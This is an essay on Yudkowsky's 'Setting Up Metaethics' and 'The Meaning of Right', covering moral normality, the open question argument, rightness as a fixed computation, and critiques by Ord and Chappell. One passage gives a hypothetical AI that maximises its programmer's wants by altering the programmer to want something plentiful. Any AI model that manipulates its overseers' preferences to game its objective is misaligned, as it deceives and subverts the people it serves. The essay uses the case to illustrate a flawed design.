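# Yudkowsky's "Setting Up Metaethics" and the requirements for a theory of rightness

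## The dispute about morality and the four conditions for an account of "should"

Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Asking whether it is wrong to eat meat is ethics, while asking what "wrong" means in that question, or whether any fact could make it true that eating meat is wrong, is metaethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* traces such questions back to Plato's *Republic*, where Thrasymachus calls justice the interest of the stronger and Socrates defends a standard that no human being invented.

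Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who worked outside the universities, wrote about the subject in the summer of 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. "Setting Up Metaethics", published on 28 July, states a problem and lists four conditions that a solution should meet. Yudkowsky offered his own solution a day later in "The Meaning of Right".

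A day earlier, in *Changing Your Metaethics*, he had tried to make readers less attached to the theories they already held. He observed that theists, Platonists and followers of Ayn Rand all agree that killing is wrong, but many of them also insist that if their own explanation of why it is wrong fails, nothing is wrong. He told them that they could still pull a child off a train track even if their theory of morality collapsed. Yudkowsky had been calling the subject "metamorality", and in the comments under that post a reader named Zubon warned him that using his own word for a much-discussed topic made him look ignorant of the literature. He resisted for a while before switching to "metaethics".

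Explaining why he cared about metaethics, Yudkowsky wrote that some people think reason drains the world of meaning, and that others have decided love is a delusion because "real" morality means spreading one's genes. The post then breaks off at the words "But the real reason, of course..." The missing reason is almost certainly artificial intelligence, because he had explained it on 18 July in *Could Anything Be Right?*. He says there that in 1999 he believed he knew nothing about morality. For all he knew, it might require the extermination of the human species, and if so, that was what should happen. He expected a superintelligent machine to work out the answer. But a machine has to run some particular computation, and a programmer who knows nothing about rightness has no reason to expect one computation rather than another to find it. Anyone who wants to build an AI that does what is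 right therefore first needs some idea of what "right" refers to.

### Two intuitions about morality

Yudkowsky sorts people's intuitions about morality into two camps. The morality-as-given camp holds that morality is fixed. People can form and revise beliefs about what is right, but their wishes don't change it. The morality-as-preference camp holds that morality is a desire that exists only in particular people.

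Yudkowsky grants each view an advantage. Morality-as-given matches the way people talk. We say that slave-owners were mistaken, that abolition was progress, and that wanting to murder someone doesn't make it right, and none of this sounds like a report of our tastes. Morality-as-preference fits more easily with reductionism, the view that everything, including minds and values, consists of the parts physics describes, with nothing extra added at higher levels. Desires are states of brains, and brains are made of atoms, so explaining morality as preference doesn't require anything more.

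In "Moral Complexities", posted on 4 July, Yudkowsky asked both camps awkward questions. He then wrote two dialogues in which Subhan defends morality as preference and Obert defends morality as given, and warned that neither character speaks for him.

The preference camp has to explain why "I want the pie" and "it is right that I should get the pie" seem to be different claims. In *Is Morality Preference?* Subhan suggests that talk of right reminds hearers of a desire they already have, such as a desire to feed the hungry. Obert finds this unrealistic, since people who don't get their due feel indignant, and a failed reminder is no reason for indignation. A harder question is why anyone would want to change their terminal values, the things they value for their own sake. These values seem to change over the centuries, and people call some of the changes progress. Subhan replies that if you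 wander at random and compare every past position with where you now stand, you will always see an advance toward the present. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it doesn't explain the reformers who said that their society was doing women a great wrong, and who would have got nowhere by announcing a personal preference. The preference camp also has to explain duty. Obert's example is a German who hides Jews in the basement while dearly wishing to stay out of it.

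The other camp faces questions that are at least as hard. Could everyone be wrong about morality, and about every method of correcting the mistake? If so, Subhan asks in *Is Morality Given?*, how does such a morality differ from a stone tablet that reads "Thou Shalt Murder", with no reason attached? How does a universe in which murder is wrong differ from one in which it is right, and how did any human detect the difference? Subhan also imagines Space Cannibals, aliens whom no fact or argument could persuade that killing is wrong. Obert thinks they are mistaken, but when asked where the mistake lies, he can only guess at "a bad axiom".

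Subhan also argues from coincidence. Natural selection gave human beings parental love and a preference for happiness over pain. If moral truth is independent of us, it is remarkable luck that these same things are good. A commenter gave a stronger version of the argument. If evolution, game theory and the spread of ideas fully explain why murder seems wrong to us, then the fact that it seems wrong is no evidence about an independent moral reality, even if there is one.

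### The open question and the gap between "is" and "ought"

Behind these questions stand two puzzles from academic philosophy, and "Setting Up Metaethics" mentions both.

G. E. Moore published the open question argument in 1903. It tests any proposal that identifies goodness with an ordinary feature of the world, such as pleasure. Someone who understands the words "pleasant" and "good" can ask without confusion whether a pleasant thing is good, but nobody who understands the words needs to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. So "good" does not mean "pleasant", and Moore thought that every similar proposal would fail the same test. Yudkowsky's version starts from the slogan that happiness is the sum total of goodness. He points out that you would have to argue for the slogan, which suggests that happiness and rightness were different concepts to begin with. That leaves the question of what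 the concept of rightness was.

Moore went on to conclude that goodness is a different property from any natural one, a step many philosophers reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives water as the usual counterexample. One can intelligibly wonder whether water is H2O even though it is, so two concepts may pick out a single property. Michael Ridge's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, another entry in that encyclopedia, gives Moore's argument a more modest form, in which such questions at least *seem* open to competent speakers and the simplest explanation is that they are open. Read this way, the argument provides evidence, which a better explanation could outweigh. According to McPherson's *Open question argument* (2015), the most influential modern defences connect the argument with the role ethical concepts play in deliberation. Its force seems to come from this connection, since I can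 establish that an act would be pleasant and still have to decide whether to do it.

The other puzzle comes from David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that no "ought" follows from an "is". I can infer from someone's pain that something bad is happening only if I also assume that pain is bad, which is already a value judgment. Hume's point concerns inference, while Yudkowsky asks the broader question of how there can be any "ought" at all in a universe of mere "is". A person might accept Hume's logic and still believe in moral facts, but Yudkowsky wants to know where such facts could be among particles that have no "should-ness" in them.

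Some of his readers denied that there was anything to find. One proposed rewriting moral statements as conditionals, so that "you ought not to murder" becomes "if you murder someone, we will punish you". Another objected that this is only a prediction, which gives me no guidance unless I already know whether punishment is bad. This objection seems right, and it is the same point Hume made.

### The four conditions

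What we should want, Yudkowsky writes, is a metaethic that meets four conditions:

1. It adds up to moral normality, with room for moral error, moral progress, and duties that hold whether or not one wants them to.
2. It fits a non-mysterious universe and makes no exception to reductionism.
3. It does not oversimplify the moral arguments people have or the many terminal values they hold.
4. It answers all the "impossible questions".

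The case for moral normality is that a theory without these features seems to be about something other than morality. If a theory says murder becomes right whenever I feel like it, it describes my moods. It is less clear how much the condition requires. On a weak reading, a theory must allow that people can, in some sense, be wrong about what is right, improve morally, and have duties they dislike. Even a theory that makes morality depend on human minds can meet this requirement, since people misjudge what their own deepest values imply. On a strong reading, error must be possible whatever anyone's values are, so a whole species could be wrong with no way to correct itself. The strong reading settles the dispute in favor of morality-as-given before the argument starts. Yudkowsky doesn't say which reading he means, though his question about the stone tablet suggests it can't be the strong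 one.

One commenter tried to meet the four conditions by tracing morality to evolved impulses that differ from other emotions because we expect everyone to share them. I may be surprised if you don't share my fear, but I may get angry with you if you don't share my outrage. On this account, moral error is a failure to apply one's moral system correctly, and moral progress is a move to a system that is more coherent or has better results. But in a dispute with aliens who lacked these impulses, nothing in the universe would settle who was right. The commenter counted that as a shortfall, though it isn't one on the weak reading.

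The argument for the reductionism condition is that no other feature of human psychology has turned out to need an ingredient outside physics. Facts about law, politeness and happiness all meet the condition, and so would a morality of mutually useful conventions. But the condition is stricter than what philosophers call naturalism. Ridge notes that some self-described naturalists, including Nicholas Sturgeon, take moral properties to be both natural and irreducible. To meet Yudkowsky's condition, they would have to show that calling these properties irreducible adds nothing to the world beyond a way of describing it.

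One condition is that a theory must not oversimplify morality. People care about fairness, truth, freedom, love and much else, and they argue about how to weigh these against one another. A theory that reduces everything to one value has probably left something out, and Yudkowsky had already written a series of posts about moral answers that were too simple. But this is an odd condition for *metaethics*, because whether one thing or many things are worth having for their own sake is ordinarily a question within ethics. A utilitarian who answers "one" has made no mistake about the meaning of words. The condition is easier to defend as a requirement for accurate psychology, meaning that a theory should correctly describe what people value and how they argue, even if it also implies that they are wrong about some of it.

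The fourth condition is easier to meet than it looks, because for Yudkowsky, explaining why a question seems unanswerable can count as answering it. It looks the hardest of the four because it covers Moore's question, the origin of "ought", and everything in "Moral Complexities". Yudkowsky's model for this kind of answer is his treatment of free will. People feel that they could have acted otherwise, even though physics may be deterministic. He resolves this by describing how a brain labels certain future states as reachable when it chooses among them. Understood as this label, "could" makes sense and doesn't conflict with physics. He concedes that morality differs somewhat, because after we learn how the mind produces its sense of "should", we can still ask whether that is how we *should* calculate it, which is itself a moral question.

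None of the conditions is outlandish on its own, but it is hard to hold moral normality and reductionism together. Professional philosophers have the same difficulty. In the encyclopedia's entry *Moral Anti-Realism*, Richard Joyce finds that much of the debate comes from the tension between the position people find intuitive and the one that is easier to defend on metaphysical and scientific grounds.

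### Four theories against the list

The view that "right" means "what I want" is compatible with physics but conflicts with moral normality. Obert imagines a pill that makes him prefer murder. On this view the pill makes murder right, whereas by common sense it only makes Obert dangerous. Two people arguing about murder would also not be disagreeing, since each would be reporting a different set of wants. Subhan defends the view by widening "want" to include ideals, values, and whatever a person would want after hearing more arguments. This accounts for much moral error, because people can then be wrong about what they want. They also can't change it at will, any more than they can decide that salad tastes better than a cheeseburger. But Obert complains that Subhan can relabel anything a mind does as a "still-more-modified 'want'", which leaves the theory without definite content. The wider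 definition also doesn't solve the problem of the pill, unless the theory ties "right" to the wants I have now.

"Goodness is happiness" does better on normality than its critics sometimes allow. People can be wrong about what makes others happy, societies can get better at it, and I may have a duty to make someone happy when I would rather not. Happiness is also a state of brains. But the theory seems to fail on oversimplification, and it faces Moore's question. Suikkanen, in *Naturalism in Metaethics* (2016), recounts how philosophers abandoned simple analyses of this sort early in the twentieth century because of Moore. A modern defender would drop the claim that "goodness" means happiness and present the identity as a discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O. The defender would add that we prize truth and freedom because they tend to make people happy. However, chemists could show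 that H2O does everything water does, and it is hard to say how anyone could show the same for happiness and goodness, since the dispute is partly over what goodness does.

Moore believed in moral properties outside the natural world. This view gives Obert everything he asks for, explains why the open question stays open, and allows any number of distinct goods. It clearly fails the reductionism condition, though, and the questions about the tablet and the coincidence apply to it fully. Defenders answer with the "companions in guilt" argument that we can't see or touch numbers either, yet nobody gives up arithmetic for that reason. This is a serious reply to the charge that non-natural facts are strange or unknowable in principle. It is a weaker reply to the problem of the coincidence, because it doesn't explain why natural selection, which favored traits that produced more offspring, should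 have left us with accurate moral beliefs. A defender can also reject the reductionism condition itself. Whether reductionism holds for morality is the point in dispute, so a list that assumes it can't count as evidence against someone who denies it.

Error theory holds that moral claims purport to state facts of a special kind and are false because there are no such facts, much as an atheist views religious claims. J. L. Mackie defended it in 1977, partly on the grounds that moral disagreement is widespread and persistent. On his account, set out in *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, people's judgments reflect the ways of life they take part in, and this explains the disagreement better than the idea that some cultures have poor access to the moral facts. The theory satisfies reductionism and can describe human values in all their complexity. But it implies that "slavery was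 wrong" is untrue, which puts it about as far from moral normality as a theory can be.

An error theorist will say that this is the finding, and that it is no more a defect than atheism's failure to preserve prayer. Some would keep moral talk as a useful fiction, a proposal of Joyce's that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error theory and fictionalism* calls revolutionary fictionalism. Yudkowsky's post rules out one answer of this type, on which morality is mere preference and all contrary intuitions are wrong for unexplained reasons. An error theorist who explains where the intuitions come from avoids that objection.

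### Whether the list decides the answer in advance

The sharpest criticism in the original thread came from a regular critic who signed as Caledonian. He wrote that nothing is so fatal to inquiry as "deciding what the answers are before the questions are asked". He also questioned why intuitions should matter at all, since physics got going when people stopped deferring to them. Another reader asked why a theory should add up to "normative normality" any more than to "theological normality".

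Joyce independently makes the comparison with physics. Many people expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving. Newton's theory predicts that it will go straight, and nobody counts this against the theory. Joyce also doubts that common sense has a settled view of morality to preserve. People are reluctant to defer to moral experts, for example, which would be odd if they thought of morality as a body of independent fact.

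Yudkowsky's reply was short, and about half of it concerned whether to ban Caledonian from the blog. He said the four conditions were what we *should* want, not what he had wanted. He had "thought quite differently" when he first investigated the matter, and had not known how it would come out. Caledonian answered that a claim about what everyone should want needs much more support than a report of one's own wishes, and that Yudkowsky had not given enough support even for the latter.

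Caledonian has the better argument in this exchange. The history is believable, given what Yudkowsky thought in 1999, and it is evidence against the suspicion that he wrote the list to protect a lifelong prejudice, but it gives a reader no reason to accept the list. And if he knows the conditions are right because he has finished the theory, then the fact that the theory meets them is not independent evidence for it.

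Yudkowsky had a better argument available in *Could Anything Be Right?*, published ten days earlier. *Could Anything Be Right?* borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. If you believe that beavers live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds, you have no beliefs about beavers, true or false. Some of our beliefs about a thing have to be right for us to be talking about it. The same should hold for rightness, so an inquiry that begins by discarding every moral intuition has no subject left. This also weakens the comparison with physics, because physicists who discarded the intuition about the curved path still had the ball and the tube, and could watch where the ball went.

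The argument shows that we must keep some intuitions, but not which ones or how many. Kip Werking, commenting on that post, objected that a moral intuition we find in our DNA is as arbitrary as a commandment we find on a tablet. The beaver argument answers him only about what the word "morality" means. It doesn't show that moral progress is real or that duties bind people who don't care about them. An error theorist can agree that both ideas are part of the word's meaning and still conclude that there is no such thing as morality. Moral normality therefore belongs on the list as a description of what any theory has to explain, but Yudkowsky wanted a theory that preserves it, and the list gives no argument for that.

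## The answer in "The Meaning of Right": rightness as a fixed computation

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky treats "should" the way he had treated "could" in his account of free will. He advises anyone who doesn't know what rightness is to ask first how their brain comes to call things right. That question has no moral content, and cognitive science could in principle answer it.

As he had conceded, this leaves open whether people ought to judge that way, a moral question they can only answer with the moral sense they have. He calls this a loop and sees no way out of it, since "you can't argue morality, or any kind of goal optimization, into a rock". The same is true of reasoning, since anyone who wonders which of their habits of thought are unreliable has to use their present brain to find out.

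Yudkowsky denies that the loop amounts to a rule that people should trust whatever they feel, which would make it a poor guide. He imagines a man who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that this is his moral intuition. Yudkowsky replies that the man can examine the disgust, weigh it against everything else he cares about, and reject it because a marriage between consenting adults hurts nobody. One part of a moral outlook can therefore correct another, but this process can't correct a mistake that runs through every part, which is the kind of error the strong reading of moral normality would require.

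### Planning backward from the child on the tracks

Suppose a train is heading for a child on the tracks and flipping a switch would stop it. Pulling a string flips the switch, and pressing a button pulls the string. If you should flip the switch, you should pull the string, and if you should pull the string, you should press the button. Yudkowsky calls rightness "contagious backward in time". In the years when he doubted all his moral beliefs, he found it easy to imagine that human life had no value, but he never thought to imagine a morality in which one should save the child, should not flip the switch, should pull the string and should not press the button.

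Possibility spreads in the other direction. If I can press the button, I can get the string pulled, and if I can do that, I can get the switch flipped. A planner can therefore work from both ends, marking every state its available actions lead to as reachable and also marking every state that leads to the child living. When a state has both marks, the planner has a chain from an action it can take to the child's survival.

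Yudkowsky describes a simple machine that does this and then carries out the plan. The marks inside it could be single bits with meaningless names, and the machine has no concept of morality. He proposes that the human sense of "should" is how a far more elaborate decision process feels from the inside.

The backward chain has to end in terminal values, and planning alone can't settle which values those are. We press the button to pull the string, pull the string to flip the switch, and flip the switch so that the child lives. Some people say the child should live because it might grow up to be a scientist or a trading partner, but that only raises the question of why those outcomes matter. Stopping too early is also dangerous, because a mugger can claim that you should hand over your wallet because he should have your money.

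Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objected in the comments that "should" doesn't always flow backward. If the only way to press the button is to shoot someone who will then fall on it, you can't know that you should save the child until you have looked at everything on the path. Ord therefore thought it better to search forward and choose the best path as a whole. Yudkowsky answered that wrongness also flows backward from the shooting and outweighs the rightness. Ord replied that philosophers add up goodness and badness in this way, but not rightness and wrongness.

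Ord is right about the wording, but this does little to weaken the theory. A planner can pass back a running total instead of a yes-or-no mark, adding each step's value, which may be negative. If the value of a path is the sum of the values of its steps, this planner will choose the same path as one that searches forward.

### A property that the mind computes

Unlike the simple machine, people also reason about rightness as if it were a property of things. Someone who notices that Martha and Fred ought to look after their child, and that Jane and Bob ought to look after theirs, may conclude that parents in general have this duty. Yudkowsky suggests that natural selection reused an older ability to reason about properties, such as whether an animal is poisonous. Reasoning this way saves effort, because a hunter who knows that carrying water is generally a good idea doesn't have to work it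 out again before every hunt. But it also makes rightness seem to be in the act itself, like an electric charge.

He uses an example from arithmetic to explain what is wrong with this impression and what isn't. A mind might automatically see every group of objects in terms of its remainder after division by five. Seventeen objects would look "2-ish" to it, as two objects would, because 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. The mind's owner might not know how to count, and might mistakenly suppose that 2-ishness was an extra ingredient in the objects. But the owner would still be correct to call the seventeen objects 2-ish, and anyone who called them 3-ish would be wrong. There are also general laws to discover. For example, any group that leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by ten leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by five.

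A later restatement of the theory, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, makes the same point with six apples on a table. No apple carries a tag with "6" on it, yet there are six of them even when nobody is looking. People can miscount them, and a pill could change how many they believe there are, but neither changes the number. According to Arbital, physical tags of rightness wouldn't help, because our brains couldn't perceive them and we would have no obvious reason to care about them.

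These examples refute the argument that nothing can be right because particles have no rightness in them, but they don't establish that rightness is a computed property. Rightness is a computed property only if people's brains carry out some reasonably stable computation when they judge acts to be right, and Yudkowsky himself makes stability a condition. We can write down the procedure for counting apples and check that it is stable, but nobody can do this for moral judgment.

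### What "right" refers to

For the simple machine, "should" stands for "leads to the child living". Yudkowsky says that for a human being it stands for an enormous computation that includes whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether the outcome is just, and much else. The computation also includes the arguments that would change the speaker's mind. The speaker's present values therefore approximate the ones they would hold if they had heard all the arguments, insofar as those arguments lead to definite conclusions. People can't write this computation down, any more than they can list the neurons in their brains, but they use it all the time.

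The computation includes arguments people haven't heard yet, so it leaves room for moral error and moral progress. If the right arguments would have moved a slave-owner to free his slaves, he was already wrong by his own standard when he bought them. Whether real slave-owners were like this is a question of fact. A commenter, TGGP, doubted that they were and asked how many people had ever given up seriously reprehensible conduct because of a really good ethical argument.

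Robin Hanson asked whether these arguments are supposed to move us to act or only to agree that an act is "moral". In the first case, he argued, morality is what we would want after thinking everything through. In the second, we still need to know what we are agreeing to. Yudkowsky replied that there ought to be a separate word for the interpersonal, prosocial values that we expect others to share and that don't always outweigh our other values. People often call these values "morality", but he thought this usage would be confusing.

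His "right" is therefore broader than moral duty, and closer to what one should do all things considered. This makes duty harder to explain than it first seems. On this account, the German who hides Jews in his basement is doing what he should only if their lives outweigh his own safety, given everything he values.

Yudkowsky then uses the word "sexy" to distinguish two kinds of function. As a two-place function, "sexy" takes an admirer and a person admired, so its answer changes with the admirer. As a one-place function, it takes only the person admired and has one particular taste built in. He says "right" is a one-place function that takes a situation and does not take the judge as an input.

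The pill that creates a desire to kill shows the difference. With a two-place function, I would enter my drugged self as the judge, and killing would count as right. A one-place function has no input for a judge. It still depends on who died and whether people are happy and free, so killing still counts as wrong. I might go on to kill people, Yudkowsky says, but something other than morality would be controlling my actions. This is the answer Obert wanted about his own pill, and it gives me a reason to refuse it. One reader with a background in programming pointed out that the one-place function is the two-place function with the person already filled in, which is where the charge of relativism comes from.

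### Why happiness is good

Many questions about rightness have informative answers. I can ask whether things turned out right and learn that the child survived. I can also know all the facts and still need a long argument to see which choice is right, just as I might need to work out that 2 + 2 = 4. But if I ask why happiness is good and replace "good" with what it stands for, I am asking why happiness matches a list that includes happiness, survival, justice and individuality. Yudkowsky compares this to asking why 4 = 4. His answer to Moore is that "right" and "that big function" refer to the same computation, so anyone who could write both out in full would get A = A.

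This explains well why it is so hard to say what makes happiness good, since there is nothing further to say. But it doesn't explain why Moore's question feels open. Nobody who understands "4 = 4" wonders whether it is true, but people who understand the word "good" do wonder whether a proposed definition of it is correct.

Other parts of the theory do better. People can't inspect their own computation, so they can only test a definition of rightness by trying it on cases. Most proposed definitions also pick out just one part of rightness, and for any part we can imagine another that overrides it. For example, Yudkowsky judges that it would be wrong to drag the child off the tracks if everyone on Earth then became unable to love. Every short definition will therefore fail in some cases. Yudkowsky thinks rightness is simply the sum of its parts, but people may infer from these failures that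 a single perfect criterion lies behind them all. Arbital replies to Moore that the identity between rightness and the whole computation isn't supposed to be obvious, and that seeing it may take long thought and many arguments.

The philosopher Frank Jackson had already given a similar reply to Moore in 1998. Hatzimoysis (2002), in *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited*, quotes Jackson's comparison with a long addition, whose result we can sensibly doubt even when it is correct. Hatzimoysis thinks the comparison is deeply flawed because everyone agrees that both sides of the sum are numbers, but philosophers dispute whether rightness is the same kind of thing as a natural property.

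The sum only has to block Moore's step from an open question to two different properties, and a single open question about a true identity is enough for that. The objection would be strong if the sum were meant to prove that rightness is a natural property, but Yudkowsky argues for his identification separately, on the grounds that it preserves ordinary moral talk and adds nothing to physics.

McPherson connects Moore's argument with deliberation, and that version is harder to answer. Suppose someone handed me a complete printout of my computation, and it implied that I should give away most of what I own. I could still ask whether to do it. Yudkowsky would answer that I'd be using the same computation to ask, so enough reflection would lead me to agree. That may be true, but I have to decide before I have heard every argument, while the question is still open for me.

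### What Yudkowsky cannot give back

Yudkowsky promised his readers that he would take away nothing of value, but he lists some hopes he can't satisfy. He has no perfectly trustworthy procedure to offer. There is no source of morality outside humanity, and no moral argument that would persuade every possible mind.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for giving up an outside source of morality. The first is that evolutionary psychology explains, beyond reasonable doubt, where morality came from. This reason is weaker than he makes it sound, because the history of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can accept all of evolutionary psychology, though they still have to explain the lucky coincidence that Subhan complained about. The second reason is that an outside source would do us no good. If a great light in the sky told us that pain is better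 than happiness and that we should kill babies, we would still have to decide whether to obey. This argument is stronger, but it only shows that we would have to judge an outside authority for ourselves, and such an authority might still exist.

Yudkowsky holds that a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips, could understand our moral arguments perfectly well and not be moved by any of them. Arbital adds that the maximizer doesn't disagree with us about what is right, because it is following whatever plan leads to the most paperclips.

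The commenter Allan Crossman objected that morality could be objective even if a paperclip maximizer never accepted it, since for any objective fact there is presumably some possible mind that could never be convinced of it. This seems right, and we don't doubt arithmetic just because a badly designed mind might reject it. Yudkowsky asked in what sense such a morality would be objective, beyond the senses his own theory already allows. Crossman could naturally answer that the paperclip maximizer would be making a mistake, but he would then have to say what the mistake is, which Obert couldn't do for the Space Cannibals.

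### Ord's summary and the two calculators

After rereading the post, Ord summarized the theory as saying that "I should X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed, which includes knowing all the relevant facts and having access to the best philosophical arguments. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, posted in August 2008, and explained why with an example from AI.

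Suppose a programmer tries to build an AI that does what the programmer wants. The AI gives a world a score of 20 if the programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X, and a score of 60 if the programmer strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y. If X is hard to get and Y is as plentiful as iron atoms, the AI will do best by altering the programmer to want Y and then supplying a lot of it. We don't judge futures this way. If we did, we would be glad to have someone make us want something plentiful.

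Yudkowsky compares the two ways of judging to two calculators. When you press 2, +, and 3, the first calculator works out what 2 + 3 is, so only 5 is correct. The second works out what it will display when you press those keys, so whatever it displays is correct. He says people are like the first calculator, except that they can't print out the question they are answering. "I should X" means that X answers a fixed question, which begins "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" and continues through a thousand other things.

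Ord's version gives the wrong result for the pill if we apply it to the person who has taken it. A fully informed person with a desire to kill might well attempt to kill, and it would follow that they should. But Ord could avoid this by tying his definition to what the speaker is actually like now, which would make the two accounts much closer than Yudkowsky's correction suggests.

Their further exchange supports this. Ord asked where a person's question comes from and described Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. He asked whether her question is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that it includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to the arguments, and that "should" ordinarily refers to what the arguments would lead her to value. So Mary should promote everyone's pleasure, as Ord's summary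 also implies.

They still differ over what may properly change Mary's mind. Yudkowsky says that a new fact, but not a drug, may properly change someone's values, and he concedes that this is itself a moral judgment. That judgment comes from the same computation it helps define, so his definition of "should" contains the loop he began with.

### Frank Jackson's moral functionalism

Yudkowsky has said that he worked out his position himself and afterward looked for the closest match in academic philosophy, which he found to be Jackson's moral functionalism. Jackson and Pettit (2023) explain in *Moral Functionalism* that, on this view, moral words get their meaning from their place in "folk morality", the network of beliefs people have about which acts are right, how moral ideas bear on one another, and how moral beliefs affect conduct. "Right" refers to whatever property fills the place of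 rightness in that network, or in the improved version people would reach by removing its mistakes and contradictions.

Both theories explain rightness without adding anything to the natural world, define it by many connected judgments at once, and treat our present moral opinions as open to revision. But Jackson and Pettit start from a public language, and they test any theory by whether it explains how people come to mean the same thing by "right". Yudkowsky starts from a computation in one speaker's brain, so he has to explain afterward why other people's computations should match it.

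Hatzimoysis raises a difficulty about the improved network that also applies to Yudkowsky. If the theory says that our moral views improve through "critical" reflection and "fair" debate, it uses value words to explain value words. Yudkowsky can reply that the standards for a good argument are also part of the computation, and so are facts about the speaker's mind like the rest of it. This keeps the theory reductionist, but it means that someone with bad standards of argument has those standards built into what they mean by "right".

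Even sympathetic summaries classify the theory differently. Arbital counts it as moral realism because it holds that there is a fact about how right something is. The wiki of LessWrong, the rationalist community's site, describes Yudkowsky as a cognitivist (someone who holds that moral sentences are true or false) but not a moral realist.

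## Whether the answer escapes relativism

In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers to explain Yudkowsky's theory, writing that he could not work out Yudkowsky's position even though metaethics was his specialty. He listed the points he thought he understood. Yudkowsky accepted the first four, including that no simple function captures human values. He called the fifth, that nothing is fundamentally moral, "questionable" because he could not see what it would be like for something to be fundamentally moral.

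The explanation Muehlhauser found clearest came from Richard Chappell, a philosopher who had been criticizing the theory since 2008. Muehlhauser wrote, "You're speaking my language, thanks!" and said he hoped Chappell's explanation really was Yudkowsky's view.

### Chappell's reconstruction

Chappell's explanation relies on rigid designators, which are terms that refer to the same thing in every possible situation we describe with them. The name "Benjamin Franklin" is a rigid designator, unlike the description "the inventor of bifocals". If somebody else had invented bifocals, the description would refer to that person, but the name would still refer to Franklin.

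Something has to fix what a rigid term refers to. For many years, a metal bar kept near Paris set the length of the meter. Heating the bar would have made it longer than a meter without changing how long a meter is. People had used the bar to pick out a length, and after that "meter" referred to that length.

According to Chappell, Yudkowsky's "right" works the same way. It stands for certain goods because the speaker would value them after some suitable (and, Chappell says, rather mysterious) idealization. The speaker's values correspond to the bar. This explains why a pill that changed my values would not change what is right. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2011 when he said that the preferences of a man called Gary are about things like fairness, not about Gary's preferences.

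Yet Yudkowsky didn't see his view as rigid designation. In "By Which It May Be Judged" (2012), he imagines three people who come across a pie at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks equal shares are fair, and Xannon thinks it would be fair to take everyone's idea of fairness into account. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy, and argues that fairness can't be whatever people think is fair, because that definition is circular. Several philosophers had told him that this sounded like rigid designation, but he answered that he cared about fairness itself and the words were only "window dressing".

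Yudkowsky seems to have thought that everybody must use a rigid term in the same way. Commenters pointed out that "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid even though people elsewhere could give that name to a different man. One of them then restated Chappell's reconstruction for him as the view that morality is about love, friendship and so on, and that desires only explain how our moral concepts came to pick those things out. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded good to him, though he wanted a version that avoided the word "reference". The reconstruction is therefore probably fair, despite the disclaimer.

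### Disagreement between people with different values

One of Chappell's three objections to the theory, as he reconstructed it, concerns disagreement. He holds that people can share the concept of a moral reason and still disagree, at the most basic level, about what gives us such reasons. On Yudkowsky's theory, each speaker's "right" refers to whatever that speaker's idealized values pick out. If two people's basic values differ, they mean different things by the word, and both may be speaking the truth. Chappell concludes that the theory rules out a real kind of disagreement, so it can't be an account of what people mean by "right".

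Chappell imagines himself with the terminal values of a serial killer. Murder would still be wrong in that situation, because the actual Chappell is describing it in his own language. But the murderous Chappell would speak a slightly different language, in which his sentence "Murder is right!" would be true. The two would be like surveyors whose countries define the foot differently. If one says a wall is ten feet high and the other says it isn't, they haven't contradicted each other. In Chappell's more ordinary example, Bob opposes abortion, Jane favors it, and no further information would change either one's mind. Yudkowsky's theory implies that Bob and Jane don't disagree about abortion, though most people would say they do.

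Philosophers more often use disagreement as an argument against moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the ancient example of Sextus Empiricus, who noticed that one person thinks something is good while another thinks it is bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Chappell is asking what Bob and Jane are claiming, so his argument doesn't depend on whether there are any moral facts. They could be contradicting each other even if both claims were false.

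Yudkowsky had answered an earlier version of the objection in "Moral Error and Moral Disagreement", posted in August 2008. In that version, Bob argued with Sally, and Chappell supposed that Bob's own morality indisputably prohibits abortion. Yudkowsky would not grant this, because Bob can't observe the output of his own morality. He compared Bob's morality to a very short computer program that prints so many symbols that their count has more than a thousand digits. Someone could have the whole program in front of them and still be wrong about what it will print.

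Bob could be mistaken in several ways. He may have false beliefs about what fetuses are aware of. He may be confused about consciousness, and so define personhood in a way he would reject if he understood consciousness better. He may have rejected his Christian upbringing as a bad influence without noticing that it still affects how he weighs the considerations. Or he may have added rules to his morality only because he thinks God's word makes things right.

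Yudkowsky then describes what Bob and Sally would say if they were unrealistically sophisticated. Each believes that most human beings would come to agree with them if they knew the same facts and heard the same arguments. They therefore treat the question as a shared one, on which at least one of them must be mistaken. They admit that their values might differ fundamentally, as a person's differ from a paperclip maximizer's, in which case both would be wrong to think they meant the same thing by "right". But Yudkowsky thinks this is an extreme thing to believe about another human being. Even a psychopath shares our frame of reference if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about other people.

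This is a good answer to the 2008 objection, because it shows that two people can argue about abortion for years without either of them misusing a word. Chappell replied in 2011 that it allows for more errors but not for a new kind of error, since Bob's mistakes about his own values are like mistakes about how to reach a goal he already has. On Yudkowsky's theory, Bob and Jane would have nothing left to disagree about if they knew every fact and every consequence of what they knew. Chappell thinks they might still disagree.

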